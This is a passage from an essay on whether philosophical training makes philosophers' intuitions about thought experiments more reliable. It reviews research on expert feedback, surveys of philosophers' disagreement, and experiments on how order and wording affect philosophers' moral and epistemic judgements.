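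Horvath tests for mastery by asking whether philosophers' verdicts differ greatly from the public's. This test can show that philosophers don't judge much better than the public, but not that they judge badly. Mathematicians and shopkeepers, for example, agree about 7 + 5 because both get it right. Most people give the textbook verdict on Gettier cases, which leaves little room for philosophers to do better.

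He advises philosophers to argue for their case judgements almost always, however strong their intuitions, unless everyone in the debate already accepts the verdict. If they have only an intuition to offer, they should say so. Two philosophers who merely report opposite intuitions have nothing to say to each other, whereas a critic can examine a stated reason. Researchers are also supposed to support claims that aren't trivial, and philosophers can plausibly claim to be skilled at arguing.

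This advice is sensible, but following it can weaken a refutation. Gettier's verdict refuted a theory because people were surer of the verdict than of the theory. Philosophers still can't agree on how to state the principle about luck, so a refutation that depended on it would be weaker than one that relied on the verdict alone. It may be better to give both the verdict and the principle and say which one the argument depends on.

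If philosophers took the advice, experimenters could study whether the arguments work. Tomasz Wysocki tried this in 2017 with the story of the stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Neither an argument that the character knows the time nor an argument that she doesn't had a significant effect on participants' answers. This result suggested that philosophers' arguments might be rationalisations of verdicts they had already reached. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment and got the same result. But Wysocki's argument for knowledge had appealed only to the belief's usefulness, which is a poor reason to call it knowledge. When Horvath and Wiegmann used better arguments and presented them as a conversation between friends, people's answers did change. Some of these arguments favoured the verdict that most philosophers reject, so an argument that changes people's minds may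 not lead them to the right answer.

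## Whether philosophical training can produce reliable intuitions

Many philosophers rely partly on how a case strikes them, and defenders of the expertise objection say that training makes these reactions more accurate. Research on which kinds of experience improve people's quick judgements can help assess how likely that is. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in professions where judgements can be checked against outcomes.

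### Where practice improves judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. But they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires cues in the situation that reliably go with whatever the person is judging, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

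Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies seem to have had both reliable cues and quick feedback. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who asked them about particular babies identified a set of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Share traders also get quick feedback but can learn almost nothing from it, because if public information contained a reliable sign that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

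Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself. When the patients fell ill as he had predicted, he became more confident in a skill he didn't have.

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues drew on research of this kind in 2010 when they questioned philosophers' expertise. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts*, one of their main sources, that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. In lists that Kahneman and Klein reproduce, he found expertise among chess masters, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors, accountants and photo interpreters. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers,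 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. The tasks in the first list tend to be repetitive and predictable, with good feedback, and they usually concern things that don't change.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both the list of professions whose experts judge well and the list of those whose experts judge poorly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than they predict hail. Philosophers might likewise be expert at finding gaps in an argument but no better than anyone else at judging whether the person in a Gettier case has knowledge, so it isn't enough to ask whether they are experts. Their confidence in their intuitions can't settle the question either, because Kahneman and Klein found that people can't tell a skilled intuition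 from an unskilled one by how it feels.

According to Buckwalter's *Intuition Fail* (2016), Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues object that philosophers rarely find out whether an intuition was correct and have no independent evidence against which to adjust their intuitions. Weinberg and Stephen Crowley had made a similar point a year earlier, writing that chess players, livestock judges and meteorologists meet a huge number of cases and soon learn the right answer to each.

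### What could do the work of a biopsy

Radiology, Fine's own example, meets these conditions fairly well. Suppose a radiologist thinks a shadow on a lung film is a tumour. A pathologist can examine the tissue, a surgeon can look inside the chest, or a scan three months later may show that the shadow has gone. None of these checks depends on anyone's impression of the original film. The feedback can be slow and may never reach the radiologist. It probably teaches her more about her false alarms than about her misses, since nobody takes a biopsy from a patient whose film looks clear. Still, over a career she can learn which shadows matter, and her teachers learned the same way.

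It is hard to find an independent check on the verdict that Smith doesn't know. An established theory of knowledge can't provide one, because philosophers test such theories against verdicts like this. If a theory fitted hundreds of other cases, that would give us some reason to correct a single stray verdict, but it wouldn't show whether the verdicts as a whole were reliable.

Everyday life gives people some feedback on their judgements about knowledge. A man who says he knows the shop is open, then finds it shut, takes back his claim to know. Such experiences teach people that knowledge requires truth. But in a Gettier case the belief is true, so nothing goes wrong to prompt a correction. Someone who asks Wanda the time while she is looking at her stopped clock gets the right answer. If he relies on the clock again an hour later, he will be late and may conclude that it is broken, but he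 still won't have learned whether Wanda knew the time when he first asked.

The feedback philosophers get most often is other people's opinions. A student who thinks that Smith does know soon finds out that her teacher disagrees. Andow (2018), in *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, thinks critics have gone too far in saying that philosophers get no feedback at all. In his view they get a fair amount of indirect corroboration, enough for us to expect some improvement, though it is rarely fast, unambiguous or fully reliable. But a colleague's agreement is useful only if the colleague is a good judge, and we have no independent way to check her verdicts either. When a teacher corrects students until they give the textbook verdict, their agreement may only reflect that training, so it is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

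Mizrahi finds the same circularity in the claim that philosophers are born with better intuitions, as some people are born with better eyesight. An optician can test eyesight with a chart, but if the only test for good philosophical intuition is agreement with professional philosophers, we can't use that test to show that the professionals have it.

This doesn't prove that philosophers judge cases badly, but it removes the usual reason for expecting practice to have made them good at it. Weinberg draws a stronger conclusion, which *A Modest Response to Empirical Skepticism about Intuitions* (2014) describes in order to answer it. He holds that a source of evidence that makes errors is "hopeless", and shouldn't be trusted, if we have no decent way of detecting and correcting them. In *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, Weinberg adds that philosophers' present methods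 can't provide all the error detection they need, so they must borrow some of it from the sciences.

Even when we don't know the right answers, we can partly check whether judgements are reliable by testing whether they are consistent. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple formula from each clinician's past judgements, and on new cases the formula nearly always did better than the clinician it copied, probably because it treated similar patients alike and the clinician didn't. Similarly, we don't need to know what knowledge is to see that a philosopher who gives opposite verdicts on different days about whether a character in the same story knows something must be wrong at least once.

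### How much better philosophers need to be

Williamson thinks his critics have set the standard too high. In his 2011 reply to Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues, he asked who had claimed that professional philosophers outdo undergraduates at thought experiments by as much as grandmasters outdo beginners at chess. He listed three conditions that favour expertise: repeated practice with fast and accurate feedback, a task that people can break into parts, and the use of outside aids. He thought philosophical training might meet "about two and a half" of them.

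The middle condition does seem to hold, since philosophers can break a case into parts. In Gettier's story, for example, they can ask separately whether Smith's belief is true, whether he is justified, and whether he is right by luck. Formal logic is an outside aid of a sort. The missing condition is presumably feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider essential. Breaking a task into parts and using logic also help more with reasoning about a case than with the immediate reaction to it, so Williamson's reply works better for case judgements in general than for intuitions.

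Whether a small improvement is enough depends on what one needs the judgement for. Weinberg (2009), in *On doing better, experimental-style*, uses colour vision as an example. It has various quirks, but we can trust it to tell a red traffic light from a green one. To read a litmus strip, we do better to hold it against a printed colour chart. Similarly, ordinary competence, which the public already has, is enough for clear cases of knowledge and ignorance. A philosopher choosing between two theories usually needs verdicts on closer cases. For those, she needs an improvement that protects her from the errors that surveys have found, and being a somewhat more careful reader may or may not do that.

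Williamson has also objected to the use of Shanteau's research, because Shanteau counts people as experts if their own profession recognises them as such, and many philosophers obviously meet that standard. This is true, but it doesn't help philosophers much, because the psychiatrists and stockbrokers on the second list also had their colleagues' respect and still performed poorly. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* avoids the problem by defining expertise partly as superior, repeatable performance. On that definition, nobody can say whether philosophers are experts at judging cases until someone finds a way to score their judgements.

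### Talking people into better intuitions

Elijah Chudnoff thinks that intuition is in many ways like perception and that both can improve. On his account, an intuition can give us knowledge when a claim seems true to us and we are aware of whatever makes it true, much as seeing a cup can tell us that there is a cup on the table. In a blog post on his book *Forming Impressions* (2020), Chudnoff says that much of philosophy consists of philosophers talking one another into what they think are better intuitions. They make a case look different by drawing distinctions, clarifying meanings and suggesting analogies. Nobody has to be a recognised expert for this to work.

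Chudnoff uses it to defend a reader of Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose she agrees with Kripke that John is talking about the man who stole the proof, and then learns that something irrelevant sways survey participants' answers to the question. Chudnoff thinks she needn't suspend judgement. The case comes in Kripke's second lecture and, unlike the participants, she has read the first. She knows that other influences affected her intuition, so evidence about the irrelevant one doesn't yet show that her intuition is unreliable.

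A reader of the post objected that if nothing keeps irrelevant influences out, and nothing filters the results afterwards, philosophers are drawing careful distinctions among bad data. The distinctions may make the data more coherent, but philosophers could achieve that in many incompatible ways. Chudnoff replied that it is enough to know in general that practices such as drawing distinctions often help, and that we may rely on other intuitions to know this.

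The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A radiologist can talk a student into seeing a fracture by tracing a faint line with her finger. We believe the student now sees better because we can check where the bones were broken. Without such a check, we couldn't tell a good teacher from a merely persuasive one. But Chudnoff's claim about Kripke's reader would be easy to test. An experimenter could give some participants the first lecture, or a fair summary of it, and see whether irrelevant factors still change their answers about John. Steadier answers would support him, though they would show only that the lecture makes readers more consistent.

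In *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From* (2015), Helen De Cruz argues that many of the intuitions behind the method of cases come from spontaneous ways of thinking that develop early in childhood and that we use in other areas of life. On this more modest account of philosophical training, philosophers learn to draw these intuitions out. Gettier, on her view, was good at inventing a story that makes almost any reader see that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

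De Cruz's account fits the research on feedback better than Chudnoff's does. A philosopher who invents a case often finds out within minutes of presenting it at a seminar whether it produces the reaction she wanted. She can learn from this how to get the reaction, but that skill doesn't make the reaction correct. If the intuitions themselves come from common human ways of thinking, the public has them too, and the expertise objection no longer gives a reason to set the public's answers aside.

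### Why philosophers don't practise

Musicians practise scales, mathematics students work through sets of equations and firefighters rehearse rescues. Andow points out that philosophers don't practise their intuitions in this way. They practise writing essays and testing arguments, and they meet many cases, but always in order to discuss some theory. No textbook includes a set of cases just for students to practise their judgement on. The lack of such practice is odd if intuitions are one of the main sources of evidence in philosophy and training improves them.

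Andow considers several excuses philosophers might give for not doing formal exercises. They might get enough practice informally, not need to be very good, gain too little from the exercises, or have better uses for their time. He finds all of these weak, particularly from people who think existing training has already made a difference worth mentioning. They also concede that practice would be worthwhile if time were unlimited. He suspects most philosophers would find the idea of formal exercises bizarre.

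Andow guesses that at some level most philosophers don't believe training improves intuitions. Training may make them quicker to grasp a case and better at ignoring distractions, but they want the intuition itself to be untutored. Teachers rarely tell a first-year class that its intuitions are faulty. He thinks that when philosophers object to surveys, they mostly doubt that the participants have understood the story. He doesn't claim to have proved any of this.

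The idea may also seem absurd, even to philosophers who trust their intuitions, because students would have no independent way to check their answers. A student can work through fifty equations alone because she can check each one, but given fifty stories about clocks and lookalikes, she could only compare her answers with her teacher's.

### Failing the way experts fail

Buckwalter asks whether philosophers fail in the ways experts do, rather than whether they succeed in the ways experts do. He describes four weaknesses of genuine experts.

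Experts' skill doesn't transfer far. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon showed chess players positions of about 25 pieces and asked them to rebuild these from memory. Stronger players did much better with positions from real games, but not significantly better when a computer had shuffled the pieces. Experts are also poor at predicting what beginners will do. Pamela Hinds found in 1999 that experienced mobile phone users predicted beginners' performance less accurately than other beginners did, and that reminding the experienced users of their own early difficulties hardly helped.

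Experts also skip details. After reading about a patient with a heart infection, experienced doctors remembered fewer facts about the case than advanced medical students did, because they had gone more directly to the diagnosis. Finally, knowledge can push experts towards the wrong answer. Jennifer Wiley asked people for a word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". Baseball enthusiasts did worse than others at finding "glass", apparently because they read "plate" as a baseball term and looked for another.

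Buckwalter sees similar failings in philosophers. They wrongly predicted that ordinary people would be less willing to ascribe knowledge when the stakes are high. For centuries most of them treated truth and evidence as the only things that matter to knowledge. In recent surveys, however, people's judgements about what someone knows also depended on how she ought to act and on whether the outcome was good or bad. In an experiment about bias, Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben asked two groups of Yale undergraduates to design a study of the same question, but gave them opposite hypotheses. Each group's study produced some support for the hypothesis it was given. Philosophers who invent cases may be open to the same bias, since they nearly always know which answer they are hoping for.

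Buckwalter argues that if philosophers make the kinds of mistakes that experts make, those mistakes can't prove that philosophers lack expertise. This seems right. But people with no expertise also misjudge what others think and favour their own hypotheses, as the Yale students did, so these mistakes give us no reason to think that philosophers are experts or that they aren't. One of the parallels between philosophers and other experts is also shaky, because Dunaway and colleagues found that philosophers could predict several of the field's best-known results. Buckwalter calls the comparison suggestive and says that only direct studies of philosophers could confirm it.

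Buckwalter's argument also supports the expertise objection less than it first appears to. If philosophers are experts of the normal kind, we should trust them less when they judge cases outside their own specialism, say what ordinary people would think, or judge cases on which their own theory depends. A philosopher of language, for example, would have no special authority on Gettier cases. Buckwalter adds that surveys could give philosophers some of the feedback they lack by showing them where their intuitions go wrong. If he is right, defenders of philosophers' expertise have a use for the experiments they were trying to set aside.

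### Whether trained philosophers agree

When nobody can check the answers, we can still look at whether the judges agree. The best evidence on this is David Bourget and David Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), which reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey. In the survey, 1,785 philosophers gave their views on up to 100 questions, most of them about theories and a few about famous cases.

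In the experience machine case, you can plug into a machine that would give you a lifetime of pleasant illusions. In the footbridge case, you can save five people by pushing one man in front of a trolley. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one behind. In the teletransporter case, a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy out of new matter, and the question is whether you survive. The percentages below combine those who accepted an answer with those who leaned towards it. The remaining respondents gave other replies, such as that they were undecided.

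| Case | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Would not enter: 77% | Would enter: 13% |
| Footbridge | Don't push: 56% | Push: 22% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 39% | Take one box: 31% |
| Teletransporter | You die: 40% | You survive: 35% |

These figures allow a simple argument from disagreement.

1. If a question has one right answer and most trained judges can reliably find it, most of them will give the same answer.
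2. On several famous cases, trained philosophers don't give the same answer.
3. So either those questions have no single right answer, or training doesn't enable most philosophers to find it reliably.

The disagreement in the survey also limits how accurate philosophers can be. If the majority is right in each case, 56% of those who took a side are right about Newcomb's problem, 53% about the teletransporter and 72% about the footbridge. The first two figures are hardly better than tossing a coin.

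The argument doesn't extend to philosophers' judgement in general. These cases are famous largely because they divide people, and radiologists who saw only the most doubtful films would disagree a good deal too. The survey also recorded considered opinions, often reached after years of argument, rather than first reactions. Knobe's idea that the same person often has both intuitions would explain some of the split. Even so, decades of training and discussion haven't settled these cases among philosophers. For these cases at least, a philosopher can't dismiss other people's verdicts by pointing to her training, because equally trained colleagues are on both sides.

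Williamson thinks that disagreement should make philosophers only somewhat cautious. He points out that eyewitnesses often contradict each other about recent events, yet nobody concludes that we learn nothing by looking, and that other disciplines live with disagreement among trained people. Weinberg answers that those disciplines learned to live with such problems by changing their methods. Medical researchers adopted blind trials, and lawyers still argue over what to do about unreliable witnesses. Early psychologists who relied on trained people's reports of their own experience couldn't repair the method, and psychology gave it up.

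Agreement among philosophers is also weaker evidence of reliable intuitions than it seems. Weinberg notes that a thermometer stuck on one reading is as useless as one whose readings jump about. Philosophers agree much more about the Smith case than about the teletransporter. Teaching may explain some of that agreement, but it can't explain all of it, because most people who have never studied philosophy give the same verdict about Smith.

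## Whether trained philosophers are less swayed by order and wording

Several experimenters have tested whether philosophers' verdicts change when only the order or wording of the cases does. Their results bear directly on premise 3 of the expertise objection, that training makes philosophers much less prone to the errors surveys have found in lay participants. Horvath proposes that this premise requires, at a minimum, that irrelevant factors affect philosophers substantially less than they affect other people, across a wide range of cases in the philosophers' own field.

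### Two trolley cases in both orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, describe two experiments, from 2012 and 2015, that used pairs of cases philosophers have discussed for decades. In the main pair, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar either by diverting it towards one person on a side track (Switch) or by pushing a man into its path (Push). Many people think Push is worse. Some philosophers explain this with the Doctrine of Double Effect, according to which it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause a death as a side effect of saving them.

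The 2012 participants included philosophers, academics from other fields and people with no advanced degree. Across all the groups, 70% rated the two kinds of killing as equally bad if they read the Push-type case first, compared with 54% if they didn't. Another pair of cases compared snatching a life jacket from a drowning person with failing to offer him your own. Order changed the share who rated these equally bad by 11 percentage points among people without an advanced degree, 19 among academics from other fields, 13 among philosophers, and 21 among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism in ethics.

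Order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. After everyone had judged the same cases, 62% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect if they had read the Switch-type cases first, but only 46% did if they had read the Push-type cases first. Non-philosophers showed no such shift on this principle, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers were better at finding a principle to fit what they had just said.

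In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman designed a study to give expertise its best chance of reducing the effects of order and wording. They emailed members of American university departments and got answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used stories about runaway boxcars that most philosophers would recognise at once. They also told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over each case as the others.

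Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came after Push. Push's average changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. These averages combine philosophers and non-philosophers, but the experimenters found no significant difference between the two groups in the size of the shift. Telling participants to reflect made them more likely to rate the two killings differently, but it didn't reduce the effect of order.

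The effect of order was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect (77%), had held a stable opinion on them (40%) or had expertise on them (20%) than among other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two killings equally bad when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them, but it is no evidence that specialising reduces the effect.

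The effect of order on principles did not reappear in 2015, when 59% of the philosophers tested endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect if they saw Switch first and 62% if they saw it second. We therefore have much better evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases than that it changes the principles they accept.

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, objects to the rating scale. Philosophers mostly argue about whether diverting the trolley is permissible, and someone can think that two acts are both impermissible but that one is worse. The complaint is reasonable, but other researchers have found order effects when they asked professional ethicists what is acceptable. In 2020 Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer gave ethicists a version of Push with nine people in danger, along with a complicated case called Six Options. In Six Options the agent can push one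 man, but the other choices include dropping two people through a trapdoor and redirecting another train at the cost of four lives. According to Kauppinen, 32% of ethicists found pushing the man acceptable in the simple case when it came first, and 55% did when they read Six Options first.

### The same deaths in different words

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested wording, using the "Asian disease" problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Another version describes the same options in terms of how many people will die. Each participant read this problem and a matching one about a nuclear accident, in random order, with one worded in terms of deaths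 and the other in terms of lives saved. Wording and order had about the same effect on both problems, so the experimenters combined the results.

On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the options mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when the options mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The change in wording shifted the share by 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

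The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which could make it rational to prefer the safe programme in one wording and the risky one in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same gap every time. But the gap nearly disappeared on the second problem each participant read, which used the opposite wording from the first. On that second problem, 60% chose the risky option when the problem mentioned deaths and 56% when it mentioned lives saved. Participants apparently noticed the parallel with the first problem and adjusted.

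Philosophers who knew about framing effects did no better. Among those who claimed both expertise on the subject and a stable opinion about it, 24 of 28 chose the risky programme when the wording mentioned deaths, but only 8 of 19 did when it mentioned lives saved. The group is small, but the gap is 44 percentage points, and these philosophers were the most likely to recognise the problem as a well-known example of framing.

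Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of framings, five in all, on moral philosophers and lay people in a large online study. In one story, Carl is standing on a pier while a shark swims towards five swimmers. He can divert it with loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. Some were told in the same sentence that this would save the five, and others that it would kill the fisherman. The other four stories drew on the disease problem, the effect of adding an inferior option, the way people group gains and losses together, and the choice between "you" and a third person.

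By the usual statistical standard, framing significantly affected philosophers only in the disease problem, but affected lay people in both the disease and shark problems. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have a real advantage in some cases. But a significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the two effects differ in size. Across all five stories, framing affected philosophers less than lay people, but the difference could be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann also concede that the effect on lay people in the shark problem would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. By a more lenient standard, framing affected lay people in four stories and philosophers in three.

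A reader of their summary on the Daily Nous blog wondered whether the wording of the shark story was irrelevant, since "killed" may suggest that Carl intends the death. They replied that nothing in the story supports this. If lay people assume the intention and philosophers don't, the philosophers have at least understood the case better. This seems right, and it would be a modest benefit of training. But Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can predict by reflection alone where philosophers will have such an advantage, so a philosopher can't claim it for an untested case.

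### Effects that did not last, and factors that may matter

Two studies from 2013 once looked like strong evidence that philosophers' moral judgements can be swayed too. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich used a story by Bernard Williams in which Jim can save a group of captives if he agrees to shoot one of them. When the story put the reader in Jim's place, 36% of philosophers said that shooting was obligatory, compared with 9% when it was about Jim. Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% saying so when they were in Jim's place and 53% when the story was about him. In the other study, Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich reported that the smell of the cleaning product Lysol changed the moral judgements of both groups.

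Neither result is now strong evidence. Horvath and Wiegmann ran a better-powered test of the first effect, using a story about "you" or a third person, and found no effect in either group. They also mention another failed replication. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, doubts that the difference between "you" and a third person is irrelevant, because a reader knows a great deal about her own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. Horvath says that studies like the one on smell have generally proved unreliable. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, extends the point to priming in general, meaning the supposed influence of incidental cues such as a dirty desk or a cup of hot coffee. A great many priming results have failed to replicate, while framing results still look solid.

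Knobe thinks this should change how we explain framing. He says he can look at both versions of the disease problem, find the safe option right in one and the risky option right in the other, and still be sure that the two answers must be the same. These three intuitions contradict each other but are all stable, whereas we would expect unstable judgements if tiny cues were changing them. On this view framing is more like a visual illusion, which persists after we know about it, so it isn't surprising that training doesn't remove the effect. But someone who knows that two lines are the same length will say so when asked, however they look. Most of the self-declared experts who read about deaths chose the risky option, and most who read about lives saved did not, so knowing about framing did not lead them to correct for it.

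In some other studies, the factor that influences philosophers' judgements may well be relevant to the question. In 2009 Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe found that breaking a rule affects philosophers' judgements about what caused an event as much as it affects other people's. They argue that this influence is part of our ordinary concept of cause. If so, nobody made a mistake. In 2011 Eric Schulz, Edward Cokely and Adam Feltz found that warmth, a part of extraversion, predicted the view that people can be free and responsible in a determined world, among experts as well as lay people. They identified the experts with a test of skill on the free will problem. This is a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that any one person would answer inconsistently. Still, if the question has one right answer, warmth shouldn't make people more likely to find it.

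Guido Löhr's 2019 study of the experience machine tested instead whether philosophers' answers were more consistent with one another than other people's. *Philosophers' linguistic expertise* (Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot, 2022) includes it among eight studies that clearly compare how irrelevant factors or biases affect philosophers and lay people. All eight found that such factors or biases influenced philosophers, but they all concern ethics or related questions about responsibility and the good life. Few studies have tested whether a different order would change an epistemologist's verdict on a Gettier case.

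### Reading the words of a case

Fischer and colleagues looked for an advantage among philosophers at an earlier stage, when readers work out what a story says. Words automatically call up their usual associations, and readers have to suppress those that don't fit. "See" usually refers to eyesight and suggests something in front of the person. So "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" sounds odd, though it can mean that Jack knows what problems he had in the past. "Jack is aware of the problems that lie behind him" means the same but sounds better, because "aware of" more often refers to knowledge than to sight.

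Fischer and colleagues asked 92 psychology undergraduates, 72 philosophers and 22 specialists in the philosophy of perception to rate the plausibility of such sentences from 1 to 5. Philosophers were better than the students at suppressing one misleading association, giving higher ratings to sentences like "Chuck is aware of the spot on the wall behind him", which makes sense if he saw the spot earlier. But all three groups found the "see" sentences about past problems less plausible than the "aware of" ones, and the groups rated the "see" sentences almost the same. Training did not detectably help when a word's most common meaning interfered with a rarer one.

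This weakness could affect thought experiments that use familiar words in unusual senses. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined being that is physically just like us but has no conscious experience. In Fischer and Justin Sytsma's study of lay people, twice as many participants accepted that such beings lack consciousness when the description called them "zombies" as when it called them "duplicates". Fischer and colleagues conclude that experimenters can use lay participants to learn how stable philosophers' judgements are. Ratings of single sentences are too little evidence for that, since a philosopher building an argument usually has time to notice an ambiguous word. But the experiment does count against the idea that philosophers avoid such mistakes automatically because they read better.

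### How much error a shift implies

We can calculate a minimum error rate from an order or framing effect without knowing which answer is correct. Suppose a yes-or-no question has the same correct answer in whichever order the cases appear. A share *p* of people say yes in one order, and a smaller share *q* say yes in the other. The gap is *d* = *p* − *q*.

1. If the correct answer is yes, everyone who says no is wrong. In the second order that is 1 − *q* of the people, which is at least *d*, because *p* can't be more than 1.
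2. If the correct answer is no, everyone who says yes is wrong. In the first order that is *p* of the people, which is at least *d*, because *q* can't be less than 0.
3. Either way, the error rate in one of the two orders is at least *d*. The rate in the other order can't be below zero, so the average over both is at least *d*/2.

The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for wording, and the true rate is usually higher. If the risky programme is the correct choice in the disease and nuclear problems, 21% of philosophers were wrong when they read about deaths and 68% when they read about lives saved, an average of 44.5%. If the safe programme is correct, the average is 55.5%. The last column of the table gives the lower average for each result.

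| Judgement | Share in each condition | Gap *d* | Floor *d*/2 | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers: choose the risky programme (deaths / lives saved) | 79% / 32% | 47 points | 23.5% | 44.5% |
| Ethics professors: the two killings are equally bad (Switch second / first) | 56% / 26% | 30 points | 15% | 41% |
| Ethicists: pushing the man is acceptable (after Six Options / first) | 55% / 32% | 23 points | 11.5% | 43.5% |
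| Philosophers: the two life-jacket acts are equally bad (snatching first / second) | 38% / 25% | 13 points | 6.5% | 31.5% |

Most of the error in the last column comes from disagreement that would remain even if order and wording had no effect. The floor is the minimum error that the shift itself guarantees. Both figures depend on there being a single correct answer, which is doubtful for the disease problem. If the two programmes are equally good, neither choice is mistaken, and the wording only breaks a tie. A single correct answer is a safer assumption for the question of whether it is acceptable to push a man to his death.

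Demaree-Cotton uses similar arithmetic to defend moral intuitions against Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argued that framing effects make them too unreliable to trust without independent support. She points out that an intuition's reliability depends on how likely framing is to change the answer, not just on whether it can. If 90% of people call an act right under one framing and 20% do under another, she reasons, framing would have changed the answers of about 70% of them. She collected published studies of moral judgement and calculated this gap for each. The average among the statistically significant effects was about 20 points, so about 80% of people would have given the same answer either way. She thinks 80% is enough for a belief to be justified unless something else counts against it. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of clearly inadequate reliability was 55%.

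Her figure is compatible with the floor of *d*/2. A gap of 20 points means that on average at least 10% of answers are wrong, so at most 90% are right. But the 80% doesn't measure accuracy, because someone who gives the same answer under both framings may be wrong both times.

The 80% may also be too high even as a measure of stability, because the gap shows only the net change. If a new order leads 30 people in a hundred to switch from yes to no and 10 to switch from no to yes, the gap is 20 points although 40 people changed their answers. In most of these experiments, different people read the different versions, so we can't see the switches that cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave both versions of a case to the same people. They conclude that the older designs can't accurately measure how far framing changes moral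 judgements, and that their own results strengthen the case against relying on some of those judgements. James Andow adds, in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), that framing can make an intuition stronger or weaker without reversing it, which matters if philosophers give more weight to stronger intuitions.

Demaree-Cotton herself raises another worry, that several influences may act on a judgement at once outside the laboratory. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of deciding a judgement, at least one of them would decide about half of such judgements (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.49). She replies that nobody knows whether framing effects combine in this way.

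Her best point is that researchers mostly test strange dilemmas about which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when opinions are strong. Changing a few words would probably not alter anyone's view that torturing a child is wrong. This helps to defend everyday moral judgements, but it helps philosophers much less, because they often need verdicts on the strange dilemmas to choose between theories.

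### Whether familiar cases make a fair test

Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the 2012 and 2013 studies were not a fair test. Lay people were meeting these cases for the first time, while a philosopher who had taught the trolley problem for years already had an answer. We would expect her to repeat it whatever the order of the questions, whether or not training improves intuitions. Some philosophers did change their answers, but Rini thinks most of the likely explanations are harmless. Some participants may have had no real training in ethics, others may have rushed through the survey without recognising the cases, and others may never have made up their minds until the survey made them choose.

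To support the last explanation, she points out that when the first PhilPapers survey offered other answers, only 47.9% of philosophers simply accepted switching or not switching the trolley. She also notes that only a minority of philosophers seem to have changed their answers in these studies.

Rini takes one remaining explanation more seriously, which is that philosophers' verdicts may change over time. Even this is harmless if they know it, because careful philosophers don't build theories on verdicts they recognise as unstable. She borrows John Rawls's term "considered judgements" for verdicts that people hold confidently and steadily. The expertise objection is weakened only if philosophers who think their judgements are steady are wrong. She suggests testing the same philosophers twice, some time apart, asking how confident they are, and letting them answer that they have no settled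 view.

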